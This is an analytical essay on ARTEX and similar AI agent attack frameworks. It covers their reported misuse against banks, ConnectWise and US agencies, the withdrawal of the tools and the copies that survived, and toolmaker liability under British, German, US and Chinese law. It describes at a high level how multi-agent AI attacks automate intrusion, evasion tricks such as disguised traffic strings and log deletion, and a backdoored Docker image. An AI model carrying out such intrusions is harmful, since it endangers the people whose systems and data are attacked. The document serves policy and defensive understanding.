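ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought CyberStrikeAI near the end of September 2026 and removed it from GitHub at the end of November. By then the project had more than 7,400 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users) and 1,300 forks, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). Independent forks are still available, but the company warned users to question the safety and reliability of any that appear elsewhere.

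ThreatBook has replaced the free version with CyberStrikeAI Pro, part of a commercial product called RedAgents. Rapid7, by contrast, kept Metasploit open after buying it in 2009. Withdrawing the free version may have been responsible, but it also removed a competitor to the paid edition. How much safer the Pro version is will depend on whether ThreatBook checks its buyers.

ThreatBook could hardly claim in October that it did not know criminals used the tool, since its business is tracking attackers and Team Cymru had published its findings six months before ThreatBook bought the project. It could reasonably say that it shut the project down after owning it for only about two months, which is faster than most makers have acted.

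### What ARTEX does

A developer who writes in Chinese under the name Autumn-27 released the ARTEX framework on GitHub in July 2026. The FBI described it in an alert of 13 November, which the Salina Post reproduced. A user states a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX divides the work among several AI agents, which together can do everything from scouting a target to copying its data. The developer said the tool was for authorised testing within a defined scope. It collected between 1,500 and 2,000 stars in its first ten weeks, far fewer than CyberStrikeAI.

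The FBI considers ARTEX especially good at finding weaknesses in systems that get less attention than a company's main products, such as supplier portals, old services and applications for employees. Clients who hire security testers would also want this ability, because a human tester with two weeks and a fixed fee usually starts with the main website and may never reach the supplier portal.

ARTEX is also noisy. According to Microsoft, it does not try to hide its activity by default, and it sends many kinds of requests in a short time. The FBI notice *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (5 December 2026) adds that the name "artex" sometimes appears in the text that identifies the program sending each request. Stealth has counted against toolmakers since Microsoft criticised Back Orifice in 1999, so ARTEX's lack of it should count in its maker's favour. The noise gives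 victims only limited protection, because attackers can change these details and often do, and an attack can finish before anyone reacts to the alerts.

### Who has used it

The FBI says malicious use had begun by August 2026, within weeks of the release. Its alert describes attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which the intruders took the personal information of about 67,000 people. It also describes an attack on ConnectWise, which sells software to companies that manage other companies' IT. After compromising customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service, the intruders tried to sign in to more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts. The FBI does not say how many attempts succeeded.

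Microsoft has published several accounts of attack campaigns. *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub for application secrets, which are passwords that one program uses to log in to another. Programmers sometimes publish these by accident. The attackers' AI agents then used the secrets to act inside the victims' systems. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, was hosting copies of the tool as well as the leaked secrets that people used it to find.

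Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) reports that a financially motivated group Microsoft calls Storm-3358 began using ARTEX against the financial sector in October. Its *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups using the tool by late November, including Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon, which work for the Chinese state, and two North Korean groups, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet.

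On 24 November, The New York Times and the news site NextGov reported that attackers had allegedly used ARTEX against the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to Greig (2026) in *Microsoft*, an article for The Record about the company's findings. CISA has reported "numerous" incidents, but its spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were involved (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

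ARTEX was not necessarily behind the breaches that several other federal departments disclosed that autumn, or the outages that affected Microsoft 365, air traffic and several banks in mid-November. The outages began the day before the FBI's alert, and Newsweek's *What is ARTEX?* (2026) reported that officials had not linked any of them to ARTEX or to a cyberattack.

The FBI also warns that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out complex intrusions against many targets at once, and Italy's national cybersecurity team has given a similar warning about AI agents in general. This is plausible, but the users Microsoft has identified are mostly experienced. Salt Typhoon had broken into at least nine American telecommunications companies by 2024, well before ARTEX existed, and Microsoft describes the six groups it identified as speeding up work they already did. There is therefore better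 published evidence that ARTEX saves capable attackers time than that it makes novices capable. However, Microsoft may be missing some novices, since it is more likely to recognise groups it already tracks than a beginner acting alone.

Estimates of the time attackers save also vary. The FBI says that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, whereas Microsoft says this can take minutes. Both can be true, since the FBI is describing particular cases and Microsoft is describing what the tool can do in good conditions. People still choose the victims, and ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a digest of the December notice, reports that they also supervise the runs.

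### The withdrawal and the surviving copies

Autumn-27 made the GitHub repository unavailable on 8 October. In a statement quoted in *'The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere'* (Cox, 2026), the developer denied any association with the attacks and called malicious use "entirely counter to my original intent". The developer also announced that ARTEX would become closed-source and that updates would stop.

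Those two promises are hard to reconcile, unless the second concerned only the public version. The FBI's alert mentions a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO but doesn't make clear who sells it. Greig also reported that at least one Chinese company sells access to a version of ARTEX. The developer may or may not be involved in any of the paid editions.

Copies of the free version still exist in many places. When the owner of a public GitHub project deletes it or makes it private, its public forks stay up because they belong to the accounts of the people who made them. The FBI also found archived copies and local variations. Copyright helped Fortra act against pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, but it is generally of little use against copies made under an open-source licence.

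On 5 November, four weeks after the developer withdrew the code, Lake (2026) reported in *ARTEX* that the internet-scanning company Censys had found 1,465 machines with an ARTEX console open to the internet. The FBI reported more than 1,600 for about the same time. *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (The Hacker News, 2026) later reported 8,427 consoles, of which 7,596 had first appeared after the withdrawal.

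The larger figure is a running total of every internet address seen with a console between 1 June and 24 November, while the Censys figure seems to count machines online at about one time. A running total counts a console several times if its operator moves it between rented servers, but a snapshot counts it once, so the fivefold difference can't be read as fivefold growth in a month.

The withdrawal did not stop ARTEX from spreading. Only 831 of the consoles had appeared before it, over roughly ten weeks or a little more. The other 7,596 appeared afterward in under seven weeks, more than ten times as fast.

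The count doesn't show that the withdrawal made things worse, either. News of successful attacks probably attracted many new users. Security companies also install tools like this to study them, particularly after an FBI alert, and some people may have downloaded the code in September and started using it in November. Nobody knows how many consoles there would have been if the original had stayed online and its developer had kept improving it.

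ThreatRoundup points out that some of the consoles, like some Cobalt Strike servers, belong to researchers and red teams. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*, at least a tenth of the machines that Censys found were also running other malicious tools. Those machines are more suspicious, but a red team might well keep several attack tools on one server too. Careful attackers are probably missing from all the counts, because they would put the console behind a firewall. The FBI therefore thinks the real total is significantly higher.

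Withdrawing a tool also harms honest users. With the original gone, a tester who wants ARTEX has to trust a stranger's copy. In November, The Hacker News reported on a backdoored Docker image of ARTEX, a ready-to-run package that gives someone else hidden access. A testing firm that installed it could expose its clients. Criminals who download such a package could also be compromised, but they have less to lose because few of them have clients.

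### The people who keep copies online

In late November, Cox asked several people who were still distributing ARTEX on GitHub about requests to take it down. At least one refused to remove it, and Cox used the refusal as the headline of a newsletter, *I'm not going to remove the repository* (Cox, 2026).

Hosts that refuse to remove attack code usually argue that it is already everywhere, and deleting one fork out of many would barely inconvenience an attacker. But every host can make the same argument, so the copies stay available. If every copy were removed from GitHub, determined attackers would still find the code, but casual ones might not, and anyone looking would have to search in places where backdoored copies are more common.

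Hosts who keep an unchanged copy, perhaps for study, add little to what the archives already offer, while those who fix faults and add functions continue the work that Autumn-27 gave up. Maintenance mattered a great deal for Cobalt Strike, because pirates stuck with old versions were easier to detect. It probably matters less for ARTEX, since even an abandoned harness improves when its user connects it to a newer model.

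GitHub could act against a particular copy under the exception in its rules for very widespread abuse. ARTEX is a good candidate, judging by the FBI's list of victims, but copies were still on the site on 23 November, more than six weeks after the developer withdrew it. Public notices from the FBI, CISA and the Italian and Swiss cybersecurity agencies have focused on how possible victims can protect themselves.

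### How the releases compare

| Tool | Stated purpose | Price and form | Limits on misuse | Reported misuse | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT (2023) | Crime, according to its advertisement | From about €60 a month | Some blocked subjects, added late | Marketed for fraud and malware | Closed after publicity; others reused the name |
| KawaiiGPT | "Pentesting", perhaps as a joke | Free, on GitHub | None evident | Produced malicious code for researchers | Unclear |
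| HexStrike AI | Authorised testing | Free, MIT licence | Written notice; one version held back | Forum claims in 2025; CISA incidents in 2026 | Defended the tool and left it online |
| Villager | Red-team work | Free, from the Python Package Index | None evident; deletes its own logs | Mainly a feared risk | Unclear |
| CyberStrikeAI | Authorised testing | Free, then a paid edition | Written notice; human oversight and records | Fortinet campaign; attacks on education | New owner ended the free version |
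| ARTEX | Authorised testing in a defined scope | Free, then closed-source; a paid edition exists | Written statement of purpose | Banks, ConnectWise, government | Withdrew it and denied involvement |

Marketing shows fairly well what the makers of these tools wanted, but it is a poor predictor of the damage that followed. WormGPT, which was marketed for crime, has the least documented use in intrusions. The two frameworks that attackers have used most conspicuously were released with sensible statements about permission. This is roughly what one would expect, because professional intruders would choose the same software that satisfies professional testers.

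### The notice about authorised use

A written warning is easy to add, and a court would probably give it little weight on its own. Taylor Huddleston also told NanoCore's customers not to commit crimes, but his private messages proved that he had helped them break the law. Attackers also use the same vocabulary. The FBI's December notice describes malicious traffic that contains reassuring words such as "authorized" and "security-scan".

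The notice has more effect under the German rule, which requires a criminal purpose to be outwardly apparent. HexStrike AI, CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX would probably all fall outside section 202c because of how their makers described them. A tool's design also affects how believable its notice is. CyberStrikeAI's records of each test support its notice, while Villager's disappearing logs would undermine a similar one. A framework that required users to list permitted targets and blocked actions against any others would support its notice even more strongly, although anyone could remove that check from open-source code.

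### Free release and ease of use

Profit motives, customer records and private conversations helped convict earlier toolmakers. Giving a tool away removes the profit motive and usually the other two kinds of evidence. That helps ARTEX's author under American law, which depends on intention, but posting the tool openly could hurt under the British guidance for prosecutors.

There is a reasonable case for releasing a free framework, partly because the FBI now advises organisations to introduce automated testing of their own networks, so that they can find weaknesses before automated attackers do. A small hospital or town council that can't pay for a commercial product could follow this advice with free software. It would be odd to treat publishing such a tool as proof of bad intent when the government recommends the activity it automates.

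Ease of use is even weaker evidence of purpose, because professionals also pay for convenient software and nearly every AI product now has a plain-language interface. Ease of use matters more for a test based on likelihood. The less skill a tool needs, the larger the share of its users who could not have attacked anybody without it, and the harder it is for a supplier to claim that only experts were likely to use it. If Microsoft's list is representative, however, expert users are causing much of the trouble.

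### Upkeep after known abuse

ARTEX's developer knew only that somebody might misuse the framework when it was published in July. People still hosting copies in late November, after the FBI alert, knew that many people had misused it. Their knowledge would be easier to prove than the developer's, even though they wrote little or none of the code.

The legal effect of that knowledge depends on the country. In Britain, a host who refuses a removal request that mentions the FBI's alert would struggle to deny believing that criminal use is likely, although it is unclear how "likely" applies to a tool with many users. German law would probably not cover the host, because ARTEX's purpose is still testing. In the United States, the Supreme Court's ruling for the gun manufacturers suggests that indifference to crimes by unknown users isn't enough to make a host liable.

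What an update changes could matter more than when it was released. A developer who learns of attacks and then adds a check on permitted targets has responded responsibly. Making the tool's traffic harder to detect would look much worse, though there could be an innocent reason, since red teams value stealth. The exact date when Autumn-27 first heard of the abuse is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the developer kept improving ARTEX for weeks afterwards or withdrew it at once.

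### Withdrawal as evidence

Withdrawing a tool can't undo a supply offence already committed. In Britain or France, any offence of making ARTEX available would have been complete in July. The withdrawal is still evidence of the maker's state of mind, and it compares well with how other toolmakers behaved. Autumn-27 made a public statement and took the code down, whereas Ruslans Bondars discussed being discreet after learning of an investigation into Scan4You.

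A prosecutor might answer that the code had already spread widely by then and the developer gave up little by making the gesture. That argument would be stronger if the developer turned out to be selling ARTEX PRO to anyone who paid. Selling a paid edition creates customer records that free software lacks. A seller could use them to exclude suspicious buyers, as Fortra does, or ignore them and end up with the kind of evidence that led to Colton Grubbs's conviction.

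### Chinese law

Several of these tools come from China. If Autumn-27 lives there, as Greig's description of a Chinese researcher suggests, Chinese law matters most in practice, because China does not extradite its own citizens. Since 2009, Article 285 of China's Criminal Law has made it an offence to supply a program "specially" used for entering or illegally controlling computers, or to supply any program to someone the supplier knows is committing such an act. The maximum sentence is normally three years, rising to seven in especially serious cases.

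The offence applies only in serious circumstances, for which China's highest court and prosecutors set numerical thresholds in 2011. For most tools, it is enough to have supplied them twenty times, made 5,000 yuan (about $700) illegally, or caused losses of 10,000 yuan. A free framework with 1,500 GitHub stars must have passed the first threshold very early. No other supply offence described so far sets a fixed number of recipients.

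It is harder to say whether ARTEX is "specially" for intrusion. The 2011 interpretation defines such programs largely by what they can do, including getting past security measures to take data or control without authorisation. Read literally, this would cover most of the tools that Chinese testing firms use every day. A defence lawyer would answer that ARTEX was meant for authorised use, and that nothing in a program's code distinguishes authorised from unauthorised use. Rules that China introduced in 2021 are similarly ambiguous because they forbid publishing tools made specially to exploit vulnerabilities for harmful activity.

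Chinese prosecutors have applied Article 285 beyond obvious malware, including to people who sold cheating programs for online games, so a broad reading is possible. Microsoft's findings make it harder to predict what will happen to ARTEX, because two of the groups Microsoft names work for the Chinese state and would presumably want the tool to remain available.
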